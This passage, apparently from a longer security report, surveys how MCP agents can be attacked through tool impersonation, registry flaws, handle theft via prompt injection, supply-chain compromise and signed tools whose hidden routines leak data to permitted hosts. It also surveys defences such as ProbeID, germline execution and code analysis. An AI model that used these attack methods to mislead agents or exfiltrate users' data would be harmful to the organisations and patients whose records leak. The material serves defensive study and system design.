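A client that only refused duplicate names would still miss some attacks. When the hostile tool had an unrelated name, a suitable schema and claims of authority, every model except Claude Sonnet 5 selected it in some trials. The researchers repeated this test with five different unrelated names. GPT-5.4's average selection rate rose to about 25%, varying widely by name, and DeepSeek V3's reached 70%.

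The three scores of 100% in the first row are odd, because a model that guessed between tools with the same name, description and schema would pick the honest one about half the time. Something else must have favoured the hostile tool, perhaps its position in the tool list, which was not one of the factors tested. If so, an attacker whose tool appeared elsewhere in the list might do worse. Each model also chose the hostile tool in all 25 trials in which the request stressed the trusted destination or provider, so careful wording by the user did not help.

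Attackers can also offer several tools at once, though this does not always help them. With ten hostile tools instead of one, Claude Sonnet 5's rate in the first row rose from 6% to 16%. When the tools had a copied name and schema, the same increase raised Qwen3.7 Max's rate from 40% to 100% but lowered DeepSeek V3's from 28% to zero.

### Why a cautious model is not enough

Claude Sonnet 5 did far better than the other models when the hostile tool copied everything, mostly because it asked the user. Anbiaee and colleagues still argue that caution in the model cannot replace a binding between each tool and its provider. They write the attributes of a tool *t* that a model can see as

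attr(t) = {name, description, schema, other metadata}.

If two tools match on all of these attributes, no selection method that relies on them can reliably find the right one, however capable the model is. A careful model can at most notice the ambiguity. Anbiaee and colleagues propose adding the provider's verified identity as another attribute and having the client enforce it.

Asking the user to choose helps only if the client also shows something the attacker could not copy, such as each server's web address. Otherwise, a receptionist who sees two entries called `find_patient` knows no more than the model does. In GitHub's automatic workflows, there is often nobody to ask. An attacker could also use the questions to obstruct work. When ten hostile tools copied the honest tool's name and description but had useless schemas, Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user in every trial, although only one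 tool could do the job.

Caution is still valuable, because it is much better for a model to ask the user than to call the attacker's tool without asking. But newer models will probably improve less against impersonation than they have against planted instructions, because the context lacks the information they would need to tell a real tool from an impostor.

The experiment covers only one task and one honest tool, whereas a real agent may have dozens of tools, several of which could reasonably do the job. With only fifty trials, the 95% interval around Claude Sonnet 5's 6% rate runs from about 2% to 16%. The rates would probably differ in another setting, but the argument about missing information would still apply.

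Model Context Protocol recommends that clients distinguish tools with the same name, for example by putting a server identifier in front of each. This helps if the clinic's administrator chose the identifiers, so that the model sees `records.find_patient` and `scheduling.find_patient`. The name a server reports for itself is not a reliable identifier, because an attacker can copy it and, as Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) notes, the protocol does not verify it. Even with good labels, the model still chooses which tool to call, so the clinic would be safer with a rule in the client that sends every patient lookup to the records server.

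### Who controls the name: the MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of servers, and it checks that publishers control the names they use. A publisher can log in through GitHub, and the Registry then accepts only server names that begin with that account's name, such as `io.github.alice/weather-server` for the GitHub user alice. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under the organisation's name. The Registry once accepted ordinary members, so any of them could have published a server in the organisation's name or overwritten an existing one.

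A publisher can also use a domain, such as example.com. The publisher creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in the domain's DNS records (the public entries that direct traffic to a domain) or in a file at a fixed address on the website. The publishing program signs the current time with the private key, and the Registry checks the signature using the public key it fetches from the domain. Model Context Protocol notes that the Registry tries every key the domain still lists, so a publisher who replaces a stolen key must also delete the old record.

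These checks show that the publisher controlled the account or domain when publishing, but not that the publisher is honest or that the domain belongs to the company a user has in mind. An attacker can register a similar-looking domain and pass the checks. The Registry also leaves scanning the code for security problems to others.

The check has failed at least once. A listing can point to a container image (a packaged program ready to run), and the Registry checks that a label inside the image matches the server's name. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* describes a flaw in versions before 1.7.9. If the service hosting the image returned a "too many requests" error, the Registry skipped the check and accepted the listing, failing open as nr-llm's first list of forbidden names did. Any logged-in publisher could then claim someone else's image.

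The Registry is still in preview, and its operators warn that they may reset its data. They intend it to supply marketplaces, which pass listings on to clients, the software that agents run in. Model Context Protocol advises clients not to use the Registry directly. A verified name therefore protects the clinic only if the marketplace preserves the name and the client uses it when the model chooses a tool.

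### What the July 2026 edition checks

The MCP edition of 28 July 2026 strengthened the login process for remote servers. An agent's client gets its access token from an authorization server, which also logs the user in. The client must state the address of the MCP server it will use, both when it sends the user to log in and when it collects the token. Because each server must refuse tokens issued for another server, the hostile scheduling server could not open the clinic's records with a token issued for itself.

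The new edition also deals with a mix-up attack. After a login, the authorization server returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token. A client that uses several authorization servers might send one server's code to another, and a hostile one could then use it. Under the new rules, the client:

1. records the authorization server's address before sending the user to log in;
2. compares it, character by character, with the address in the reply;
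3. sends the code only if the two match.

The comparison works only if the authorization server includes its address, which the edition recommends but does not require. If the address is missing and the server has not announced that it supports including it, the client goes ahead without the comparison. A later edition of Model Context Protocol is expected to require the address. Clients are also no longer allowed to use credentials from one authorization server with another.

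The login rules cover only where tokens go and who is calling, so a hostile server could follow them all, log the receptionist in correctly and still offer its own `find_patient`. An organisation that did only the authorization check, as the NSA's wording allows, would miss the impersonation. The login rules also do not apply to local servers that the client starts itself, which take their credentials from the computer's settings.

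Removing sessions created another identity problem. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model a reference called a handle, which the model sends back in later calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker who reads or plants a handle through prompt injection could use it like a password. The protocol's maintainers advise servers with a login to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. On a server without a login, anyone who has the handle can use it, so the maintainers recommend handles that are hard to guess and expire quickly.

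Developers could adopt the new rules quickly because the official software kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported them on the day of release, according to Model Context Protocol. But Dhamsania points out that the protocol launched without an authorization framework, so servers from the first year may rest on outdated assumptions. Kale cites an April 2026 scan that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet, though the figure does not show how many require a login.

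### Signed definitions and attested servers

A digital signature could tie a tool's text to its publisher. The publisher would sign the name, description and schema with a private key, and the client would check the signature with the matching public key. Unlike a stored hash, a signature would be useful the first time a client encounters a tool. It would also let the publisher update the description without prompting the user again, although a dishonest publisher could abuse this.

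A valid signature is not enough to stop impersonation. An attacker can sign the copied description with their own key, so the client has to check whose key it is. An attacker can also copy the honest publisher's signature along with the description. To prevent this, the publisher has to include the server's address in what it signs, and the client has to compare that address with the one it is connected to.

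ETDI, proposed in 2025, adds features of OAuth, the login standard that MCP uses, to tool definitions to prevent tools from being impersonated or later changed. In *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism*, Serra proposes an optional signature on the description a server publishes about itself, with the key in the domain's DNS records. The document is a draft at the internet's main standards body and not yet a standard.

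Attestation is a signed statement, from someone the client trusts, about what a piece of software is or where it came from. Alfredo Metere proposed in 2026 that MCP require such evidence before a client admits a server. In the clinic, the client might then refuse the scheduling server, and the model would never see its tools. The protection would depend on who signs the statements and what they check before signing.

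In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that controls applied when a tool is admitted cannot reveal later changes in its behaviour, a gap that pinning also leaves.

### Testing what a tool does

ProbeID, the system Chen and colleagues built, identifies a tool by its answers. When an organisation first admits a tool that it trusts, the software generates up to 512 valid test inputs, called probes, and stores the tool's answers. Later, when several tools claim to do the same job, it takes these steps:

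1. It secretly picks some of the stored probes at random and sends them to each candidate.
2. It removes details that naturally vary, such as timestamps, and scores how far each candidate's answers are from the stored ones, from 0 (identical) to 1.
3. It chooses the closest candidate, or none if even the closest is too far away or two candidates are nearly tied.

Chen and colleagues calculated how many probes this takes. Let *N* be the number of candidates, δ the acceptable chance of a wrong choice, and γ the gap between the right tool's average score and that of the closest wrong one. If the right tool is among the candidates and the probes are random and independent, it is enough to send each candidate

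m > (2/γ²) · ln(2N/δ) probes.

With ten candidates, a gap of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, each candidate needs 48 probes. With 100 candidates, each needs 67, so an attacker gains little by flooding the list with copies, though the client's total rises from 480 calls to 6,700. A subtler impostor takes more probes to detect. With a gap of 0.1, ten candidates need 1,199 probes each.

In tests on stored answers from real tools, the researchers added eight impostors with the same description as the right tool but altered answers. ProbeID chose correctly in 95.6% of cases, while programs that choose by description did about as well as guessing, which is right one time in nine. ProbeID's errors involved impostors whose answers matched the right tool's on every available probe. Checking whether the answers were identical worked equally well in this test and needed fewer probes for tools that always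 answer the same way.

The researchers also tested an agent on 16 tasks after replacing some of its tools with altered versions. Without ProbeID, 93 of 1,476 checkable calls returned wrong values, affecting 15 tasks. With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 checkable calls returned wrong values, affecting nine tasks, and ProbeID refused 102 calls. The remaining errors came from two tools whose changes no stored probe could reveal. Every run got a perfect benchmark score, including those with wrong values, so an organisation that measured only task completion would not have noticed the errors.

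An impostor tool could answer correctly most of the time. If it does so on a share ρ of inputs, *m* secret random probes catch it with probability 1 − ρᵐ. If it gives false answers on a tenth of inputs, eight probes catch it about 57% of the time and 32 probes about 97%. The probes have to stay secret, because an attacker who knew them could have the tool answer those inputs correctly and give false answers on the rest.

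False alarms are likely to be a problem. Chen and colleagues sent the same probes to 59 tools on 16 real servers for eleven weeks, and seven tools changed their answers although the software versions stayed fixed. Three were weather tools with updated content, and three changed after a reinstallation brought in a different version of a supporting library. The seventh was a tool that recommends AWS documentation, and none of the changes looked malicious. At that rate, a clinic with 50 tools would have about six to investigate every eleven weeks.

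ProbeID also cannot detect a tool that answers correctly while secretly copying the data elsewhere. Each test runs the tool, so the clinic could safely probe its email or billing tools only in a practice environment. A full check can require up to 512 calls, which can take minutes on a slow server. Chen and colleagues have not tested ProbeID at production scale.

### Which checks are in use

| Check | What passing it shows | What it leaves open | Status |
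|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry names | The publisher controlled the account or domain when publishing | Whether the publisher is honest, or the one the user meant | In use, as a preview |
| July 2026 login rules | The token works only at the server it was issued for | Which of two servers should do the job | In use, but optional |
| Signed definitions | The holder of a particular key wrote this text | How the tool behaves | Proposed for MCP |
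| Attested admission | A trusted party vouched for the server when it was admitted | Later changes | Proposed for MCP |
| ProbeID | The tool answers as it did when the organisation admitted it | Anything its answers do not show | Research prototype |

The impersonation experiment found a weakness when the model chooses between two tools, and neither of the checks in use operates at that point. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing MCP defences by the part of the system that applies them and finds a similar pattern. Most protect individual tools, while the application that runs the agent, the network connection and the supply chain, including registries, have much less protection.

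### Approved lists or open discovery

An organisation can avoid much of this by letting agents use only tools on a fixed list, as the six agencies and AWS recommend. Others want agents to find new servers themselves and check them as they do so. Serra's draft, which is meant to make that possible, describes a standard place on a website, and a DNS record, where an agent could learn that a domain offers an MCP server.

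The best argument for a list of approved tools is that a hostile server can impersonate another tool only if its own tool is among those the model can choose from. Ordinary software can enforce the list, so the result does not depend on how cautious the model is. Choosing by description from an open pool is risky even with good models. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which attackers kept adapting their tools, and after ten rounds the share of choices that could be certified as correct had fallen to about 20%.

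A list also lets the organisation collect evidence in advance. Pinning and ProbeID both need a record from a time when the organisation trusted the tool, so neither can help with a tool that an agent has just found. For such a tool, the agent can check only the address, the domain and perhaps a signature.

The best argument for open discovery is that no list can cover every useful service. Suppose a patient asks her assistant to book an appointment with a physiotherapist whose practice runs an MCP server. Nobody could review every practice in the country beforehand, but the patient has named the practice, so the assistant only needs to confirm that the server belongs to the practice's domain. Similarly, a browser checks that a site controls the domain in the address bar and lets the user decide whether to visit.

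Lists also give power to the people who maintain them. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to email the company if they want to appear in its registry. A small publisher may wait a long time for an answer, and employees who need the tool sooner may install it themselves without anyone checking it.

Much of the disagreement depends on who chooses the provider. If the user names a practice or a company, checking the domain tests whether the server belongs to it. If the model picks a stranger's server because its description fits, the same check confirms only that the stranger controls some domain, which any attacker can do by registering one.

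The risk from an impostor also depends on how sensitive the data is. An impostor posing as a weather service receives the name of a town and can return a false forecast, but one posing as the clinic's patient lookup receives patients' names. The clinic could give agents that handle patient data a fixed list of tools, and let a separate agent, with its own context and only public data, discover new tools freely.

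Even with a list of approved servers, two of them might both offer a tool called `search`, one for medical journals and one for patient files. If the model uses the journal tool to look up a patient, the patient's name goes to the journal publisher, even without an attack. The clinic could prevent this by recording on the list which server handles each kind of request and having the client enforce those assignments.

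## A correctly signed tool that still leaks

The clinic can fix which server handles each kind of request and check who published that server's code. Even if every check passes, the code may still be malicious. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this case in November 2026. The tools did their advertised job and had valid signatures, but they leaked the user's documents, sometimes to a service the organisation had approved.

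### What a signature proves

A publisher's signature covers the exact bytes of a release, including the tool's code and any outside code packaged with it. A valid signature shows that someone with the publisher's key signed those bytes and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show what the code does when it runs. If the release contained a hidden routine when the publisher signed it, the signature covers that routine too.

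Checking the publisher still stops some attacks. The email delivery company Postmark warned of an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` that an impostor had published on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The impostor built trust over 15 versions, then released version 1.0.16, which secretly sent blind copies of users' emails to an outsider. Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, so a client that required Postmark's signature would have rejected every version.

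The same check would have failed in May 2026, when attackers released 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of web programming libraries. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the packages had valid attestations. SLSA is a framework for recording how software was built. The attackers did not forge anything:

1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated job ran the proposed code with the trusted repository's permissions.
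2. That code tampered with a store of downloaded packages that TanStack's release job later reused.
3. When the release job ran, the tampered code read the job's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the malicious packages.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and its usual release job, so a client that compared them with the expected values would have accepted the packages. The build platform met only SLSA's Build Level 2. Level 3 would have blocked this attack, because it requires a platform to prevent one build from tampering with another and to keep signing credentials away from the code it builds. But even Level 3 does not show that the source code was written in good faith, so it would not stop a publisher who wrote the hidden routine. For cases like this one, SLSA suggests a simple extra check, which is an alert for packages published by a failed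 job. Both release jobs failed, so the alert would have exposed the attack within minutes.

### A salary sheet inside an invoice request

An agent's software usually starts a local MCP server once and leaves it running for the whole session, so one process receives the inputs of every call. A hidden routine can store data from one call and use it in another. In Aun and colleagues' main example, the tool reads documents using an outside text-recognition service. The organisation lets that service receive finance data but not personnel data.

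1. The agent asks the tool to read a salary sheet, which has the label `hr`. The hidden routine keeps a copy in the process's memory.
2. The agent later asks the tool to read an invoice, which has the label `finance`.
3. The tool sends the invoice to the text-recognition service, as it should, and the hidden routine adds the salary sheet to the same request.

The signature is valid and the service is a permitted destination. The reply gets the label `finance` because the invoice was the only document in that call.

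A tool can also leak data without storing anything. Suppose the agent passes both documents in one call so the tool can annotate the invoice using the salary sheet as a reference. The agent is allowed to see both, but the service is allowed to see only the invoice. A hidden routine in the tool can copy the salary sheet into the request to the service during that call, so restarting the tool between calls would not prevent the leak.

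CaMeL and FIDES share a weakness because both label a tool's reply mainly from the tool's identity and the current call's inputs. Aun and colleagues tested this on CaMeL's published code with hand-written plans. A tool received a private email in one call and returned its text in a later call that had only public inputs. CaMeL labelled the later reply public and allowed the agent to email it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the agent from sending the private email directly. The leak was possible only if the organisation had declared the tool free of side effects, a declaration CaMeL does not check.

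### What a list of permitted destinations stops

The NSA recommends filtering an agent's outgoing traffic, and Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source program released in May 2026, does so for individual tools. It works partly inside the operating system's kernel, where it limits the files, programs and network addresses that a tool's process can use. Aun and colleagues tested all seven of its configurations, four of which use the kernel controls, with strict policies for a six-call session involving personnel, board, finance and public documents. They put a random marker in each protected document to detect when its contents reached the wrong place. The table shows how many trials leaked.

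| What the hidden routine did | Kernel controls off | Kernel controls on |
|---|---|---|
| Sent documents straight to an unlisted address | 9 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Added documents from earlier calls to a permitted request | 9 of 9 | 12 of 12 |
| Added other files the tool could read to a permitted request | 9 of 9 | 12 of 12 |

One configuration reapplies the policy before each call, but it still leaked because the process and its memory stay alive between calls. Aun and colleagues do not consider the leak a flaw in Meta's program, which controls where a process may send data but does not guarantee control over what that data is.

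In another test, a language model wrote new hidden routines for a signed note-reading tool. Of 92 distinct versions, 91 worked as the tool should and leaked a marker when no defence was in place. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's own host and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one. The overall rate of 78% depends on the mix of attacks the model happened to write. An attacker who knows an organisation filters by destination would use a permitted one every time.

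A leak to a permitted host helps attackers only if they can retrieve the data. They can if they run the host, for example because the tool's publisher also provides the text-recognition service. They can also use a large public site where anyone can have an account, such as github.com, because a hidden routine could post a file to a page they read. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, which documents a similar filter in its coding agent Claude Code, warns that allowing such a broad domain can open a path for leaks. The `postmark-mcp` package probably also got past such filters, because a blind copy leaves through the same email service as the original message.

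A program can also disguise its destination from some filters. Claude Code's filter allows or blocks traffic based on the host name a program requests and does not inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that a program could request a permitted host and reach a different one behind it, a technique called domain fronting. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, also warns that its network filter does not inspect content. An organisation can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but the proxy still has to recognise a salary sheet that the hidden routine may have encoded. Aun and colleagues' detector could decode several common encodings and was given the exact markers to look for. They did not test data loss prevention software, so their results don't show how often it would catch such a leak.

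### A fresh copy for each destination

Aun and colleagues propose germline execution, a way to limit what a tool can leak without judging its code. The name comes from the biological theory that changes a body acquires during life do not pass to its offspring.

1. When the organisation installs a tool, the software checks its signature and starts it in a confined process, the germline. This process loads the code but never receives any user data.
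2. For each call, the software lists everyone who might receive something, meaning the destinations that the tool's signed manifest declares and whoever gets the result. It groups them by which of the call's documents they may see.
3. A trusted program called the broker checks that the germline is still clean. It then makes one copy of the germline for each group, starting with the group that may see the least.
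4. Each copy receives only the documents its group may see. It gets the names of the others, with empty contents.
5. The broker delivers a request only if it comes from the copy that serves that destination.
6. The software destroys each copy once it has finished.

The call with both the invoice and the salary sheet needs two copies.

| | Copy for the text-recognition service | Copy for the agent |
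|---|---|---|
| Documents it holds | Invoice | Invoice and salary sheet |
| Its request to the service | The broker delivers it | The broker compares it with the delivered request, then discards it |
| Its result | Discarded | Goes to the agent, labelled `finance` and `hr` |

The hidden routine runs in both copies. The copy that can reach the service has no salary sheet for the routine to add. The agent's copy does have the sheet, but its request isn't sent anywhere. If the two requests match, the broker gives the agent's copy the service's reply to the other copy, so that it can finish its work.

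The software creates a copy for every declared destination, even if the tool never contacts it. It could make fewer copies by creating each one only when the copy holding all the documents tried to contact that destination, but then the arrival of a request would reveal something about the secret documents. Aun and colleagues wrote a tool that sent a request only when the next bit of a 64-bit secret was one. The service receiving the requests recovered all 64 bits when copies were created only on contact, but got no information about the secret under germline execution.

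Some tools need to keep data between calls, such as a login token. The broker stores this data outside the copies, separately for each clearance level and with labels attached. When a test tool saved a personnel record and retrieved it in a call with only public inputs, the result still had the label `hr`, and the software blocked it from being sent anywhere public.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

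Let X be the documents in a call, ℓ(x) the labels on document *x*, and c(d) the labels that destination *d* may receive. The documents that *d* may see are

V(d) = {x ∈ X : ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)}.

Aun and colleagues proved that, whatever code the publisher signed, the requests that reach *d* satisfy

requests(d) = F(m, V(d), s, t, R).

F depends only on the tool's code. The other inputs are the public details of the call (*m*), saved data that *d* may see (*s*), a fixed clock time and random seed (*t*), and the replies this copy may receive (*R*). In the example, V(d) contains only the invoice, so the salary sheet's contents cannot affect the request, even if the routine encodes data in an unforeseen way.

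The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each copy can communicate only through the broker. When a request arrives, as opposed to whether it arrives, is outside the proof.
- The germline has never held user data. The broker tests this before each copy by looking for extra threads, open channels and shared memory, and refuses a tool that has any of them.
- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the signature check and the organisation's labels are all correct.
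- The tool's name, its arguments and the names and labels of the documents are public.
- A reply from a destination counts as being as sensitive as anything that destination may receive.

The assumption about arguments is the hardest for the clinic to meet, because its patient lookup takes the patient's name or number as an argument and the broker gives the arguments to every copy. A file name that mentions a patient and her illness would also reach every copy. The clinic would have to pass such details as labelled documents and give its files neutral names.

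### Results and costs

The researchers wrote 52 signed releases with hidden code for five MCP servers. These make 51 attack cases, because two of the releases work together. They ran each case three times under each of six arrangements, for 153 runs per arrangement. In the table, the second, third and fourth arrangements each add a protection to the one above.

| Arrangement | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|
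| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| Plus labels on each reply, as in CaMeL and FIDES | 108 (70.6%) |
| Plus limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| Plus a fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Clean copies, but only one per call, holding every document | 9 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution | 0 |

In six of the 114 runs, the agent itself forwarded protected data and the tool was not at fault. Starting a new process for each call prevented most of the leaks that destination limits had missed, but a single call could still mix documents of different classes. All six arrangements completed every step of the ordinary work.

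The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so the count of zero leaks does not show how the system would do against other people's attacks. The count also includes only leaks that their detector could decode. The proof is better evidence because it covers any encoding and any signed code, as long as its assumptions hold.

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than starting a fresh process. Copies run one after another, so each one adds time. A call with three copies took 97 milliseconds, barely faster than a fresh process. Most calls should need only one copy. In a session of ordinary work, 31 of 33 calls needed one and the other two needed two. When a language model chose the calls, a typical task took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 under the other arrangements.

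Existing tools can also run this way. Four official MCP servers handled 780 calls without code changes and returned the same results as usual, except for one tool that reports the current time. But a server that keeps notes or login details only in its own memory would lose them after each call, so its developer would have to move them to the broker's storage.

### What the prototype leaves open

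The broker cannot copy a remote server, because the organisation does not run it. The broker must therefore assume that each reply contains the most sensitive data the server may receive. In one test with an honest remote tool that handled several classes of data, this assumption blocked all three of the agent's attempts to post publicly, whereas ordinary labels would have blocked one.

Copies of the tool can still signal to each other through timing, for example by slowing down the machine. Running them one at a time cut the rate of this channel from about 38–48 bits per second to at most 0.61. A nine-digit patient number holds about 30 bits, so sending one at that rate would take at least 49 seconds.

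Aun and colleagues studied only leaks. A hidden routine could still send a permitted service a command to delete files, or give the agent a false account number, and another control would have to stop it. They also leave heavy use and cloud-hosted services to future work, and their design for saved data assumes a single user.

Preventing a leak does not always reveal the tool that attempted it. The broker can detect an attempt by comparing the requests of two copies, and the clinic can then re-run the signed release to prove that it misuses data. The signature ties that proof to a particular publisher. But the broker can compare requests only in calls with more than one copy, and it raised an alarm in just 12 of the 153 attack runs. In most of the others, the clinic would have kept using a malicious tool without knowing it.

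### Brown University's approach: analyse the code first

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Brown University try to find out what a tool does before an agent uses it, because the agent otherwise has to rely on the tool's description, which may leave things out. In their example, a tool described as writing text to a file also reports the size of the text to an outside statistics service. That report could reveal something about a company's private code.

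Their software analyses the tool's code without running it and considers every way the code could execute. It lists the tool's effects, such as writing a file or sending data over the network, in a summary called a synopsis. For the file-writing tool, the synopsis shows that the text influences both a file and a network message. The agent's software compares the synopsis with the user's policy and refuses the call if the policy bans network use for private code.

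The analysis cannot determine which file a future call will write to, so on its own it would have to reject a tool that might write outside the project's folder. Adam and colleagues therefore ask the tool's developer to wrap each effect in a small sandbox, which receives its own rules with every call. A second analysis checks that every effect is wrapped and that no code can change the rules before they reach the sandbox. The researchers tested a prototype in three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one. In one scenario, an agent publishes a project to GitHub, and in the harmful version a settings file contains a secret key.

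| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The researchers tested only three scenarios and call the results preliminary. The prototype analyses only tools written in Rust. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where the same analysis would be harder and would reject more harmless tools. The prototype also takes the user's policy as given, although writing a good policy for each call may be the hardest part. A full version would need proof that a remote server is running the same code that the software analysed.

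The Brown prototype would probably miss the leak of the salary sheet. The document-reading tool has to send documents to the text-recognition service, so its synopsis would properly include that effect, and the prototype's network rules list permitted domains. Adam and colleagues also designed their system for careless developers, whereas Aun and colleagues assume a malicious developer who knows how the defence works.

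Other checks before installation did poorly when malicious code was deliberately hidden. When Aun and colleagues disguised the code of their 52 malicious releases, a static scan (using a different program from Brown's) flagged one. A test that called each tool three times with decoy data flagged 28, but missed many routines that run only on a later call or a particular document.

The two approaches could work together. Brown's can reveal an undisclosed effect before anyone uses the tool, and can let a tool write to some folders and not others, whereas the per-destination copies cannot write any files. The copies limit what a permitted request can contain. Brown's approach, if it matures, would be more useful to an organisation that installs tools from small, honest developers. An organisation that worries about a compromised publisher needs the copies.

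### A shared process connects two zones

The clinic separates its front-desk agent from its records agent by giving each its own context. If both agents use the same running document reader process, a hidden routine in the reader can take a chart from one and put it into a reply to the other. Neither agent's context would show the transfer. The shared process is therefore a third crossing between the zones, and unlike the two the clinic built on purpose, it has no restrictions on what passes through.

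A correctly signed tool can also leak data without any malicious code. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 7.1 out of 10, in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of MCP's official TypeScript software kit. As Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* explains, MCP clients number their requests from zero. If a server used one connection object for two clients at once, both could send a request with the same number, and the server could send one client's answer to the other. If a developer had reused the object to save memory, the server could have sent a patient's record to the front desk. Since version 1.26.0, the kit stops with an error when a server reuses the object, so developers must create a new one for each request or session.

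A tool's process, like an agent's context, is as sensitive as the most sensitive data it has received. Once the document reader has opened a chart, the clinic should treat everything the reader sends out as patient data until the reader restarts. This would stop the reader from using a text-recognition service cleared only for public documents. That is inconvenient, but the only new software needed is something to record what the process has received.

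The clinic can avoid most of the inconvenience by running a separate process of the same signed tool in each zone, each with its own short list of destinations. The two processes must not share files or saved data, or data could again cross between zones. Separate processes for each zone do not prevent leaks between documents of different classes within one zone, such as a chart and an invoice in the records zone. For those, the clinic can start a fresh process for each call and put two documents in one call only if every destination may receive both.

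The clinic cannot see whether a remote server's operator keeps customers, or one customer's zones, in separate processes. A separate access token for each zone limits what each agent can request, but the operator's software may still hold both zones' data in the same memory. The clinic should therefore classify a remote server by the most sensitive document it has ever received, and use a different company's server, or none, for public work.
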